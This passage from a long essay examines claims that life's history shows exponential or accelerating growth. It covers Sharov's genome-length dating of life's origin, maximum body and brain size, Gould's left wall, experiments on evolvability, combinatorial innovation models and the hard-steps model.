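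Foote and colleagues separated bivalves that live buried in sediment from those that live at least partly above it. They removed the long-term trends and compared diversity at the start of each interval with the rates that followed. Above the sediment, where space is scarcer and predators and waves are more dangerous, high diversity was followed by slower diversification, with a rank correlation of −0.44. For buried bivalves the correlation was −0.31, which was not statistically significant once they allowed for the tendency of extreme values to be followed by more typical ones. The slowdown came from fewer new genera. Extinction did not rise with diversity, whereas it did in Alroy's broader sample.

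Crowding can therefore slow diversification without imposing a fixed ceiling. Foote and colleagues suggest that mass extinctions may have kept bivalves below their limit, or that a growing supply of nutrients may have raised it. Neither group diversified faster when it was unusually diverse, although the feedback behind hyperbolic growth should have that effect. However, a test of departures from the trend could miss a feedback that works only over hundreds of millions of years.

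## Have genomes, bodies and brains grown exponentially?

Most claims of exponential growth in the history of life are about the longest functional genome, the largest body and the biggest brain of each age.

### Life before Earth

In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) measured an organism's complexity by the length of its functional, non-redundant DNA, which leaves out repeated copies and stretches with no known use. They plotted this length on a logarithmic scale against the date when each group of organisms originated. The points fell close to a straight line, which they extended back to a single base pair, the smallest unit of DNA. The line reached that length 9.7 billion years ago, more than 5 billion years before Earth formed. They concluded that life began elsewhere and arrived here through space.

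They expect exponential growth because a larger genome makes further growth easier. A gene that makes DNA copying more accurate protects all the other genes from errors, including genes added later. New genes usually start as copies of old ones, so a longer genome has more genes that can be copied. A larger genome can also build more kinds of cells and tissues, where new genes may be useful. As with Kurzweil's feedback, none of this shows that the exponent q is exactly 1.

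The line comes from Sharov (2006), *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, and is based on five points. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Group | Origin (billion years ago) | Functional genome (million base pairs) | Basis of the estimate | Doubling time since previous point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (cells without nuclei) | 3.5 | 0.5 | smallest living genome | |
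| Eukaryotes (cells with nuclei) | about 2.05 | 2.9 | smallest living genome | 570 million years |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 | 75% of a roundworm's genome | 230 million years |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 | a third of a pufferfish's genome | 570 million years |
| Mammals | about 0.125 | 480 | 15% of a mammal's genome | 200 million years |

With L as the length in base pairs and t as the time in billions of years, negative for the past, Sharov's fitted line is

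log₁₀ L = 8.64 + 0.89t

Functional genomes therefore grew 7.8-fold per billion years, doubling about every 340 million years. Sharov and Gordon give a doubling time of 376 million years, but at that rate the fitted line would reach one base pair 10.8 billion years ago. The fit has an R² of 0.97, but the doubling times between neighbouring points differ by almost a factor of three.

### Is life older than Earth, or did the rate change?

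Extending the line to one base pair assumes that genomes grew at the same rate before the earliest point as after it. Sharov had little evidence about early rates. In a review published with the paper, the biologist Eugene Koonin pointed out that Sharov represented all prokaryotes with a single point, although they were the only life on Earth for 1.5 to 2 billion years. Koonin saw no evidence that the largest prokaryotic genomes had grown in that time or since.

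Sharov answered that slower growth in prokaryotes would make the origin of life even earlier. That follows only if growth before the first prokaryotes was equally slow. Koonin proposed instead an early burst of growth, then a long standstill, then another burst when eukaryotes appeared.

Later work on the last universal common ancestor, the population from which all living organisms descend, supports Koonin. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* estimates that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of at least 2.5 million base pairs, encoding about 2,600 proteins. Sharov's line predicts only about 80,000 base pairs for that date. *A consensus view of the proteome of the last universal common ancestor* also describes an organism much more like a modern cell than a simple replicator.

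If this ancestor replaces Sharov's prokaryotes in the table, the same regression puts the origin of life about 15 billion years ago, before the Big Bang. The 2.5 million base pairs cover the whole genome, including any non-functional DNA, but most prokaryotic DNA is functional, so this makes little difference. So if the estimate for the ancestor is even roughly right, the growth rate can't have been constant.

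Going from one base pair to 2.5 million takes about 21 doublings. To fit them into the 340 million years between Earth's formation and the common ancestor, genomes would have had to double every 16 million years, about twenty times the fitted rate. Sharov and Gordon consider such a fast start implausible because early life lacked accurate copying and a ready supply of organic molecules. But early replicators may have had very short generations, and a single copying error can double a short sequence. Nobody knows whether the factors that slowed early growth were stronger than those that sped it up, and we can't find out from the genomes of fish and mammals.

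The extrapolated date also depends on how large the first genome was. Another reviewer, Chris Adami, thought life must have begun with a jump from nothing to some minimum complexity. Here is what Sharov's own line gives for different minimums:

| Base pairs in the first genome | Origin on Sharov's line (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 |
| 40,000 | 4.5 (Earth forms) |

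Adami called the paper an example of "how not to analyze data." He compared it to using four of his marathon times, which suggested steady improvement, to predict when he would break the world record.

Even if the rate was constant, the five points leave the date of origin very uncertain. Errors in the dates tend to flatten a fitted line and so push the estimated origin too far back. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) corrected for this in *Earth before life*, assuming a typical error of 500 million years, and calculated a 95% range for the prediction. Their corrected line still reached one base pair 8.5 billion years ago, but the range extended to 4.5 billion. The correction therefore shows only that the data allow an origin on Earth.

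*The tectonic cause of mass extinctions and the genomic contribution to biodiversification* (2012) fits a different exponential, using average genome sizes in groups that arose in the Phanerozoic. On this curve, genome size doubles every 178 million years. Extended back 3.8 billion years, the curve gives a genome of several hundred base pairs, which the paper describes as reasonable for the beginning of life. Two exponentials fitted to living genomes therefore give dates for the origin of life that differ by billions of years.

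### Letters, genes or cell types

Total genome length is a poor measure of complexity, because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than humans. Sharov therefore counted only functional DNA, but researchers disagree on how much of a genome is functional. For mammals, he chose 15% as a compromise. About 5% of the genome is similar across mammal species, while stretches free of transposons (pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) make up 12% or 20%, depending on the minimum length counted.

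In eukaryotes, the number of genes grows much more slowly than genome length. Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, compared thousands of genomes. A genome ten times as long has about nine times as many genes in prokaryotes, but only about twice as many in eukaryotes. If genome length grows 6.5-fold per billion years, as Juckett estimates, it doubles every 370 million years, while the number of genes in eukaryotes doubles only about every 1.2 billion years.

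Juckett restores the faster trend by adding the logarithm of the number of cell types to the logarithm of the number of genes. He suggests that complexity moved from genes to the organisation of the body. That may be true, but he changes the measure when growth in the old one slows.

Juckett extrapolated seven measures back in time, including cell volume and the energy needed to build a cell, and got an average starting date of 8.6 billion years ago. The agreement among the measures is less impressive than it looks, because they share many of the same organisms and dates, and most of the starting points correspond to a protein fragment of 33 amino acids or the DNA that would encode it. Juckett calls the analysis speculative and lists its assumptions. One of them, that chemical complexity before life grew at the same rate as biological complexity afterwards, is the point in dispute.

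### The largest organisms

Body size is easier to measure because fossils record it directly. For decades the only attempt to chart maximum size over the whole history of life was a figure by the biologist John Tyler Bonner, which showed a smooth rise but was not tied to particular fossils. In *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years* (2009), Payne, Boyer and colleagues instead used the volumes of the largest known fossils from each era or period.

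The maximum volume of organisms rose by about 16 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million billion. That is an average of one doubling every 66 million years over 3.5 billion years, but about three quarters of those orders of magnitude came in two jumps that together took up a fifth or less of the history of life. The doubling times below are calculated from the study's figures.

| Interval | Rise in maximum volume | Doubling time |
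|---|---|---|
| Jump about 1.9 billion years ago | about a millionfold | too abrupt to estimate |
| The following billion years or so | roughly none | |
| 600 to 450 million years ago | nearly a millionfold | 8 million years |
| Since then, all organisms | about a thousandfold | 45 million years |
| Since then, animals only | about thirtyfold | 90 million years |

The first jump is the appearance of *Grypania*, a coiled fossil large enough to see with the naked eye and probably a eukaryote. Some researchers interpret the oldest specimens as tangles of microbial filaments. Excluding those specimens would move the jump to as late as 1.6 billion years ago but hardly change its size. The second jump runs from the soft-bodied organisms of the Ediacaran to giant Ordovician relatives of the nautilus. Dinosaurs and whales have added comparatively little to maximum body size since.

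Missing fossils are unlikely to explain this pattern, because an undiscovered animal ten times the size of the largest known one would raise the maximum by only one order of magnitude. The earliest part of the curve is less certain because few rocks of that age preserve fossils, so the first jump may look more sudden than it was.

Payne and colleagues attribute the jumps to new kinds of organisation, first the eukaryotic cell and then the multicellular body. Neither was enough by itself. A multicellular red alga lived 1.2 billion years ago, about 600 million years before the second jump began. Both jumps roughly coincide with rises in atmospheric oxygen, and large bodies need a lot of oxygen.

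But more oxygen doesn't always help. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes an experiment of about 800 generations in which simple multicellular organisms readily evolved larger bodies when oxygen was plentiful or when they couldn't use it, while intermediate levels limited their size. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* treats oxygen as a changing constraint on evolution instead of a single trigger, and notes that life responded to its rise after long delays.

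Mammals show a similar rise and plateau on a smaller scale. In 2010 Felisa Smith and her colleagues reported that the maximum size of land mammals grew almost exponentially after the dinosaurs died out, then levelled off around 40 million years ago at a similar size on different continents. They attributed the growth to mammals filling vacant ecological roles, and suspected that temperature and land area set the limit. The curve is therefore closer to logistic than exponential. Maximum size can also fall. *Gigantism and Its Implications for the History of Life* notes that the largest land animals became smaller during the Cenozoic, while most groups of marine animals reached their maximum size late in it.

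### Brains

The paleontologist Dale Russell argued in a 1983 paper on "exponential evolution" that the highest level of brain development had risen exponentially over geological time. The economist Robin Hanson later used this trend as the first in a series of growth eras, with a doubling time of about 34 million years. That rate gives 16 doublings over 550 million years, or growth by a factor of roughly 70,000.

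Much of the growth in brains accompanies growth in bodies. The sperm whale has the heaviest brain of any animal, at around 8 kilograms, compared with about 1.35 kilograms for a human. To account for body size, researchers often divide an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for an animal of that size. A common rule for mammals is that expected brain mass is proportional to body mass to the power of ⅔. If a lineage's body mass increases eightfold, its expected brain mass increases fourfold. If its actual brain mass only triples, the ratio of actual to expected brain mass falls by a quarter.

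Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported in 2022 that the relative brain size of early placental mammals fell for roughly the first ten million years after the dinosaurs disappeared, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Several lineages later evolved relatively large brains independently. In 2024, Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton found a lasting trend toward larger relative brain size in only three orders of mammals, and it was by far the strongest in primates. A single exponential curve for the largest brains does not show these differences.

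In the human lineage, brain growth did accelerate. A skull of *Sahelanthropus*, perhaps an early member of the lineage, is about 7 million years old and held a brain of about 360 cubic centimetres. Three million years ago, *Australopithecus* had about 450, and people today average about 1,350. The doubling time implied by these figures fell from roughly 12 million years to 2 million. The two intervals are similar in length, so rate-time scaling can't explain much of the difference. Thomas Püschel and colleagues, who analysed many more fossils in 2024 and allowed for body size, also found that growth accelerated and that it happened mostly within species rather than in jumps between them. But some people already had brains of modern size 300,000 years ago, and the average has not risen since.

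### Gould's wall

In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that records can rise without any general tendency toward complexity. Life began close to the minimum possible complexity, which he called a "left wall", so organisms had room to become more complex but almost none to become simpler. As lineages varied, a few became more complex and the maximum rose, while most life remained bacterial.

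In Gould's view, the sequence from jellyfish through trilobites and dinosaurs to humans is not a main line of progress. Its members are only distantly related, and each is just the most complex animal of its time. Many lineages, especially parasites, have become simpler and done well. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), he says there is no progress in evolution.

A random walk shows how this works. Suppose 1,000 independent lineages start at the smallest possible size, which is zero on the scale used. At each step, every lineage grows or shrinks by one unit with equal probability, except that a lineage at the wall can only grow. After n steps, the average distance from the wall is

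√(2n/π) ≈ 0.8√n

and the largest of the 1,000 lineages is about 3.4√n from it.

| Steps | Average distance from the wall | Largest of 1,000 lineages | Largest if each step changes size by a factor of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 34 | 26 times the minimum |
| 400 | 16 | 69 | 690 times |
| 900 | 24 | 103 | 18,000 times |
| 1,600 | 32 | 137 | 480,000 times |

The maximum keeps rising, though more and more slowly, even though no lineage away from the wall is more likely to grow than to shrink. The first gain of about 34 units takes 100 steps, and the next three gains of the same size take 300, 500 and 700 steps.

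The last column gives typical values for lineages whose steps are proportional to their size. This is more realistic for bodies, since a change of one kilogram is trivial for an elephant and impossible for a shrew. Each step now multiplies or divides the size by 1.1, so the logarithm of size follows the same walk as before. The largest size then rises faster and faster in kilograms, roughly as

minimum size × e^(0.33√n)

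This still isn't exponential growth, because n appears under a square root. The maximum takes 47 steps to double from its value at step 100, and 174 steps to double from its value at step 1,600.

The number of lineages matters too, because a larger sample usually has a larger maximum. If that number grows exponentially, the maximum body size rises roughly linearly when the steps in size are constant, and exponentially when they are proportional to current size. Exponential growth in the largest body can therefore come from unbiased changes in a growing number of species.

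Trammer (2005), in *Maximum Body Size in a Radiating Clade as a Function of Time*, found a similar relationship in bivalves, whales and a group of sea lilies. Maximum length rose exponentially when the number of species did, and irregularly when the number of species changed irregularly. Maximum length was roughly proportional to the square root of the number of species, so four times as many species would mean about twice the maximum length.

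The simplest random-walk model does not fit the history of life as a whole. Under that model, with constant diversity, the logarithm of maximum size should have risen quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Payne and colleagues instead found two jumps separated by about a billion years of little change. A lower limit on size explains why size could spread in only one direction, but not why the spread stalled and then resumed. Explaining that seems to also require upper limits that innovations such as the eukaryotic cell removed.

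### Passive and driven trends

The biologist Daniel McShea calls a trend driven if most lineages tend to change in the same direction, and passive if it arises because lineages spread away from a boundary. Average and maximum size can rise in both cases, so he proposed three tests that use other parts of the pattern.

| Test | Passive trend | Driven trend |
|---|---|---|
| Does the minimum rise? | It stays near the wall | It usually rises too |
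| Is the spread lopsided in a subgroup far from the wall? | No, it is roughly symmetrical | Yes, as in the whole group |
| Do descendants differ from their ancestors in one direction? | Increases and decreases balance, except near the wall | Increases predominate |

By the first test, the trend in complexity across all life looks passive, since bacteria are still the most common organisms. Gould also cited two early studies that compared complexity within groups, one by McShea on mammal vertebrae and one by George Boyajian on the wavy seams in ammonite shells. Neither found a bias toward greater complexity, though Gould admitted that two studies were too few for a general conclusion.

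Horses show how comparing only the first and last members of a group can mislead. For their first 35 million years, they stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms. Then they diversified, and some lineages grew larger while others stayed the same size or shrank. If a dwarf species had been the only survivor, the trend toward large horses would be much less obvious.

A trend can also be partly passive and partly driven. In *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, Wang (2001) developed a way to separate the two components and applied it to rodent size and brachiopod muscles.

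Mammals provide some of the best evidence for a driven trend toward larger bodies. Clauset and Erwin (2009), in *The evolution and distribution of species body size*, compared 1,106 extinct North American mammals with their ancestors. Descendants were about 4% heavier on average, and the bias was stronger in animals below about 32 grams. The minimum size of mammals, about 2 grams, has probably not changed since the dinosaurs died out, so the test of the minimum would miss this bias and suggest a passive trend.

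Clauset and Erwin put this bias into a random walk with steps proportional to body size, a minimum size of 2 grams and an extinction risk that rises with size. The model closely reproduced the sizes of 4,002 recent mammal species, while unbiased steps with a minimum size did not. Only the extra bias in small mammals was essential, because a version without any bias in large mammals also worked if their extinction risk rose less steeply. The fit is therefore better evidence that mammals near the minimum size tend to evolve larger bodies than that mammals of every size do, although the comparison with ancestors supports a weak tendency in larger animals too.

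Mammals may evolve toward larger bodies because large individuals lose heat more slowly, have fewer predators and can survive longer without food. *Dynamics of starvation and recovery predict extinction risk* describes selection as pushing mammals toward an upper size of about 10 tonnes, a limit probably set by the higher risk of extinction in large species.

A 4% bias is still too weak to explain the largest mammals. At that rate, growing from 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes would take about 170 successive species. A lineage would have needed a new species every 150,000 years to do this in the 26 million years or so before mammals levelled off, but mammal species usually last a million years or more. The largest mammals must have come from lineages that grew much faster than average. *Ancestral Reconstruction* supports this with an analysis of 1,679 placental species, in which rare, large changes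 explained body masses better than many small, even steps.

Gould's argument also leaves open how predictable life's spread away from minimal complexity was. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* argues that physical and biological constraints influenced the direction of this spread, since unrelated lineages often evolved similar forms. Such constraints could make some complex bodies likely to appear eventually, even if most lineages have no tendency to become more complex.

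## Can evolution become better at evolving?

In the previous section's random walks, lineages always vary in the same way. But evolution changes how organisms vary, and the strongest case for acceleration starts from this fact. For example, bacteria differ in how often they miscopy their DNA, and animals differ in how many organs a single mutation disturbs. Such differences affect evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Organisms inherit these differences, so evolvability can itself evolve. If it tends to rise, evolution should speed up.

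A rise in evolvability may speed evolution up only once. Suppose a population gains one unit of fitness every thousand generations until a new mechanism doubles that rate. If nothing else changes, the rate will still be two units per thousand generations a million generations later. Sustained acceleration requires feedback, in which each improvement makes further improvements easier to find.

### Five possible sources

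Sex is a clear example of a one-time improvement in the ability to evolve. When two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, one organism can have both only if one of the mutations occurs again among the descendants of the member with the other. Sexual organisms can combine the two through recombination, the mixing of the parents' DNA. But once each gene is inherited independently of the others, more mixing adds nothing.

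Modular development allows a mutation to change one part of the body, such as the wings, without changing the rest. If a mutation alters ten traits at random, and each is as likely to get worse as better, the chance that none gets worse is 1 in 1,024, compared with 1 in 4 if it alters only two. A lineage can become more modular several times, but these gains also run out, because a mutation that has any effect can't affect fewer than one trait.

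Gene duplication involves feedback because, as Sharov and Gordon pointed out, a genome with more genes has more to copy. After a duplication, one copy can take on a new function while the other keeps the old one. If each gene duplicates at rate d and disappears at rate l, the number of genes G follows dG/dt = (d − l)G, which is exponential growth. But this growth can be extremely slow if d and l are nearly equal, as Juckett's estimates for eukaryotes suggest. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, about as many as a roundworm.

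Species also create niches for one another. Trees shelter insects, for instance, and insects feed birds. Benton's exponential model of diversity relies on this kind of feedback, which continues as long as new species open more niches than they close. But while more niches mean more species, they don't necessarily make each species adapt faster.

The largest changes in evolvability may have come from new levels of organization. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a series of "major transitions", in many of which units that had reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the original eight:

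| Before | After |
|---|---|
| replicating molecules | replicating molecules in compartments |
| independent replicators | chromosomes |
| RNA | DNA and proteins |
| prokaryotes | eukaryotes |
| asexual populations | sexual populations |
| single-celled eukaryotes | multicellular organisms |
| solitary individuals | colonies |
| primate groups | human societies |

These transitions changed what later lineages could evolve. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives the example of chromosomes, which may have spread because linked genes are copied at the same time and so compete less with one another. As a side effect, organisms with chromosomes became more evolvable, because they could build up networks of genes that unlinked replicators could not.

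A series of transitions would amount to feedback if each one brought the next sooner. The list shows little sign of this, because half of its entries belong to the earliest part of life's history. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* also points out that simpler levels of organization persist alongside the new ones, so a transition may make one branch of life more evolvable without making bacteria any more so.

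### Turney's simulation

Turney based his fossil predictions on a simulation in which evolvability rises although selection never favours it directly. Each of 2,000 individuals has a genome of 100 bits, arranged in 50 pairs. One bit in each pair is a trait. The other is a control bit, which locks the trait if it is 0 and lets it mutate if it is 1. Fitness depends only on how many traits match a target of 50 bits:

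fitness = (matches / 50)¹⁰

An individual with 49 matches has a fitness of 0.82, and one with 40 matches has a fitness of 0.11. Individuals are born one at a time, each replacing the least fit member of the population. After every 8,000 births the program randomly mutates 10% of the target.

Half of the newborns undergo mutation, which has a 1% chance of changing each unlocked trait and a 0.01% chance of changing each control bit. When part of the target changes, a parent can produce a matching child by mutation only if the relevant trait is unlocked. That child tends to leave more offspring, which inherit the unlocked control bit along with the successful trait. Recombination can't separate the two, because Turney allowed it to cut the genome only between trait and control-bit pairs.

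The first genomes were random, so about 50% of their traits were unlocked. This share rose to about 60% after 100,000 births and 95% after 5 million. It was still about 95% after 10 million, apparently because mutations kept relocking some traits. The average gain in fitness between successive changes of target also rose, which Turney took as a sign that evolution was accelerating.

The acceleration is real but limited. Raising the share of unlocked traits from 50% to 95% gives a population 1.9 times as many trait mutations, and unlocking every trait would only double the original number. Turney believes that evolvability could increase without limit if genomes could grow longer, but he did not test this. His measure is the share of control bits set to 1, which can't exceed 100% however long the genome is. Unlimited evolvability would therefore have to mean something else, such as an unlimited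 number of traits that can mutate.

More traits also mean more harmful mutations. About 60% of the newborns that undergo mutation keep all their traits unchanged when 50 traits are unlocked, but fewer than 1% would with 500. Longer genomes therefore need more accurate copying, which reduces the supply of useful changes to each trait. So removing the limit on length may not remove the limit on speed.

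The result also depends on how often the target changes. If it changes too rarely, selection favours locking the traits that already match, which protects them from mutation. If it changes too often, the advantage of being able to adapt has no time to take effect. Turney also found that control bits need a lower mutation rate than traits, because selection acts on them only indirectly. He expected both conditions to apply to living organisms, but had explored only a few settings of the model.

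### Digital organisms and bacteria

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar dependence on timing in a much richer system. The researchers used Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves with errors and compete for space and processing time. Each of two environments rewarded different logical tasks and penalised the tasks suited to the other environment. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population, made every possible version with one or two mutations, and counted those perfectly suited to the environment the original program was not adapted to.

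| Environment | Median number of such versions |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Switching about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switching about every 30 generations | 45,803 |
| Changing at random about every 30 generations | 16 |

Programs in the regularly switching environments had therefore evolved so that one or two mutations could take them from one way of life to the other. This helped only with conditions their ancestors had met. When Kumawat and colleagues rewarded 127 new tasks instead, these programs did no better than the rest.

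In another set of runs, the mutation rate could evolve too. Starting from 0.001, it fell to about 0.000007 in a constant environment but stayed near 0.0009 when conditions switched every 30 generations. Programs from this switching environment then evolved a median of 42 of the new tasks, compared with 30 for their original ancestor and 18 for programs from an environment that switched every 3 generations. Evolvability can therefore rise or fall, depending on the conditions. *The variability of evolvability* reports that the outcome can't be predicted from the pattern of selection alone, because it also depends on how genomes map onto fitness.

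Something comparable can happen in living cells. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) required lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to repeatedly switch cellulose production on and off. Each switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to switch in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one that had succeeded, so lineages competed on their ability to evolve.

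After three years, one of four populations had evolved a genetic switch. A sequence of seven DNA letters could gain or lose copies of itself, which turned a gene off or on. The mutation rate at this spot rose about 10,000-fold, and the share of lineages that died out at each transition fell from 26% to 10%. The switch also left lineages more time to adapt in other ways. During one phase of the cycle, 21% of the transitions that used it came with further mutations, compared with 6% of the others, and some of these mutations raised fitness.

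Each extra copy of the sequence makes further copying errors more likely, so the mutation rate could in principle drive its own increase. But every lineage that gained copies periodically fell back to one copy. Copies accumulated, up to 16 extra ones, only when Barnett and colleagues made the populations 30 times smaller and shortened the deadline to a day. They call their selection regime contrived, though they think disease-causing bacteria face similar conditions as they adapt to a host's immune system. The populations also evolved only a faster way to switch between two fixed states, which is much narrower than a general ability to innovate.

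Two of the other populations evolved mutation rates over 300 times higher across the whole genome, and the last died out. *Shaping microbiology for 75 years* notes that bacteria with a high mutation rate across the genome can succeed at first, because the genes that raise the rate spread together with useful mutations, but later compete less well as damage builds up.

Ordinary adaptation can raise or lower evolvability. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a fluorescent protein that became more robust to mutations under strong selection and then evolved a new colour more quickly. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* compared bacteria whose resistance to one antibiotic came from different single mutations. Some went on to evolve resistance to related drugs, but others did not.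 Evolvability can evolve, but none of these experiments shows it rising indefinitely.

### New things from old

Feedback could also arise without organisms getting better at varying. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". If new things arise by combining old ones, each addition increases the number of possible combinations. Three elements, taken singly or together, give 7 combinations, ten give 1,023, and twenty give over a million.

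Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, show how this can produce the hyperbola that Korotayev found in the milestone lists. If M is the number of elements and nothing disappears, the basic equation is

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + Σ Aᵢ · C(Mₜ, i)

C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i elements out of M, and Aᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new in one time step. The sum runs over every size of combination from 1 to M. The derivation then takes four steps:

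1. Larger combinations are harder to make, so let their success rate fall as αⁱ, with α between 0 and 1.
2. By the binomial theorem, the sum is then (1 + α)ᴹ − 1. In continuous time this gives dM/dt ≈ νeᵝᴹ, where β = ln(1 + α) and ν sets the timescale.
3. Call the rate of innovation ρ = dM/dt. Differentiating it gives dρ/dt = βρ · dM/dt = βρ².
4. This is the hyperbolic equation, with the solution ρ = 1/(β(t* − t)), which becomes infinite at date t*.

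Only the rate of innovation follows a hyperbola here. The number of elements grows far more slowly, increasing by the same amount each time the remaining time halves. Bellina and colleagues contrast this with world population, where the total followed a hyperbola and a model of interacting pairs is enough. They therefore reject the idea that a single process produced both curves, although the resemblance helped convince Korotayev.

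The infinity comes from treating time as continuous. In the discrete equation, each step adds a finite number of elements, so the total is finite after any number of steps. If there is one element at the start and every combination succeeds, the total goes from 1 to 2, 5, 36 and about 69 billion, and the next total has some 20 billion digits. The continuous version, dM/dt = 2ᴹ − 1, is already infinite at t = 1, when the discrete version has reached only 2. Bellina and colleagues conclude that such a date gives little information about when real growth will slow or change. The discrete model still grows faster than any exponential, so in practice limited resources would have to stop the growth.

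The model fits Modis's list with α = 0.67 and Panov's with α = 0.84. Bellina and colleagues interpret α as the fraction of combinations that succeed. But α, like the constant in Korotayev's formula, depends on how finely the list divides the past. A version of Modis's list with twice as many milestones would give α = 0.29 for the same history.

### Do genes and species combine freely?

The model lets any element combine with any other, which describes most life poorly. A beetle can't use a gene from an oak tree, and species that can't interbreed don't share innovations through sex. Within a species, recombination mostly produces new mixtures of existing gene variants.

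A hundred elements that combine freely give about 10³⁰ combinations, but the same hundred split by such barriers into ten isolated groups of ten give only 10,230. If new groups of ten keep forming, the number of combinations rises in proportion to the number of elements, so growth is exponential instead of hyperbolic. Growth could still explode if the groups kept getting larger, but gene numbers in animals show little sign of this.

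Some combinations do cross these barriers. Bacteria take up genes from distant relatives, and viruses and other mobile DNA carry genes between hosts. The eukaryotic cell arose when one cell took in another and the two became a single organism. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* calls this transition "egalitarian" because it joined unrelated partners. The transitions to multicellular bodies and insect colonies are "fraternal" because they joined relatives. Relatives contribute largely the same genes, so fraternal transitions do not combine separate inventions in the sense the model requires.

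The theory may fit better inside a genome, where existing genes can fuse, exchange parts or come under new controls. Even there, a combination must work well enough to survive before it can contribute to the next one. Bellina and colleagues say their model's main limitation is that it leaves out external factors, such as scarce resources.

### Hard steps

The hard-steps model starts from the opposite assumption, that progress depends on a few very unlikely events. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983 after noticing that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year lifetime. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts. He concluded that intelligent observers normally need far longer to evolve than their star allows, so they evolve on only a few planets and usually appear late there (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment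 of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*).

Suppose that three steps must happen in order, that each takes 50 billion years on average, and that a planet is habitable for 5 billion. The chance that all three happen in time is about (5/50)³/3!, or 1 in 6,000. On the lucky planets, the steps behave like three random points on a line, because each was about equally likely to happen at any moment. On average such points divide the line into equal parts. If there are n steps and the planet is habitable for a period T, the average date of step m is

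tₘ = mT / (n + 1)

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, notes that the gaps between steps are the same whatever the steps' exact probabilities, as long as they are all small. A step that takes 500 billion years on average leaves the same gap as one that takes 50 billion. The model therefore explains a long series of advances without any change in the speed of evolution.

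Mills and colleagues found five popular candidates for hard steps in earlier proposals. The table compares their approximate dates, based on fossils and chemical traces, with two patterns. The third column applies Watson's formula to five steps and a habitable period of 5.6 billion years from Earth's formation. The last column keeps the first and last dates and spaces the others evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in a hyperbola that ends near the present.

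| Step | Date (billion years ago) | Hard-steps average | Even logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| Eukaryotes | 1.65 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| Animals | 0.57 | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.0003 | 0.1 in the future | 0.0003 |

The dates fit the hard-steps pattern far better, but the choice of events has probably improved the fit, as it did for Kurzweil's list. Supporters of the model have used even spacing as a test for candidate steps, and Watson rules out several early transitions partly because they are too close together. The fit is also closer than the model predicts. Individual steps should typically fall 0.8 to 1.1 billion years from their average dates, but all five fall within about 0.3 billion. Still, the comparison shows that a list of fundamental changes can end with humans without showing any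 acceleration.

### Rare events or a slow planet?

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five steps was improbable. The main reason for thinking they were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but other origins may have left no trace. Algae and plants get their photosynthetic structures from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired similar structures independently 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

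An innovation can also prevent its own repetition. The first organisms to use a resource may exclude later competitors, or they may change the environment so that the innovation can't arise again. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it.

Mills and colleagues suggest that each step happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it. They estimate that humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere has reliably provided only for the last 400 million years or so. Eukaryotes and animals need much less, but there probably wasn't enough oxygen even for them until about 2.2 billion years ago. The explanation is weaker for the period after that, since some estimates suggest there was enough oxygen for simple animals hundreds of millions of years before their first known fossils. Mills and colleagues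 present their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

Their account does contain a feedback, because life produced the oxygen that later life needed. But oxygen has stayed near its present level for about 400 million years, so its rise can't explain any acceleration since then.

Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and adds them to the hard-steps model. If the steps before the last one are followed by waiting periods that total D, the average date of the last step becomes

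tₙ = (nT + D) / (n + 1)

The original formula gives four hard steps if humans appeared 80% of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years. A total delay of 1.5 billion years reduces this to two or three. Apart from humans, Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell. He leaves out complex multicellular life because it evolved several times. Observations of other planets could help settle the dispute, because oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life should be common on suitable planets if Mills and colleagues are right, and very rare if Watson is.

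### The quiet middle

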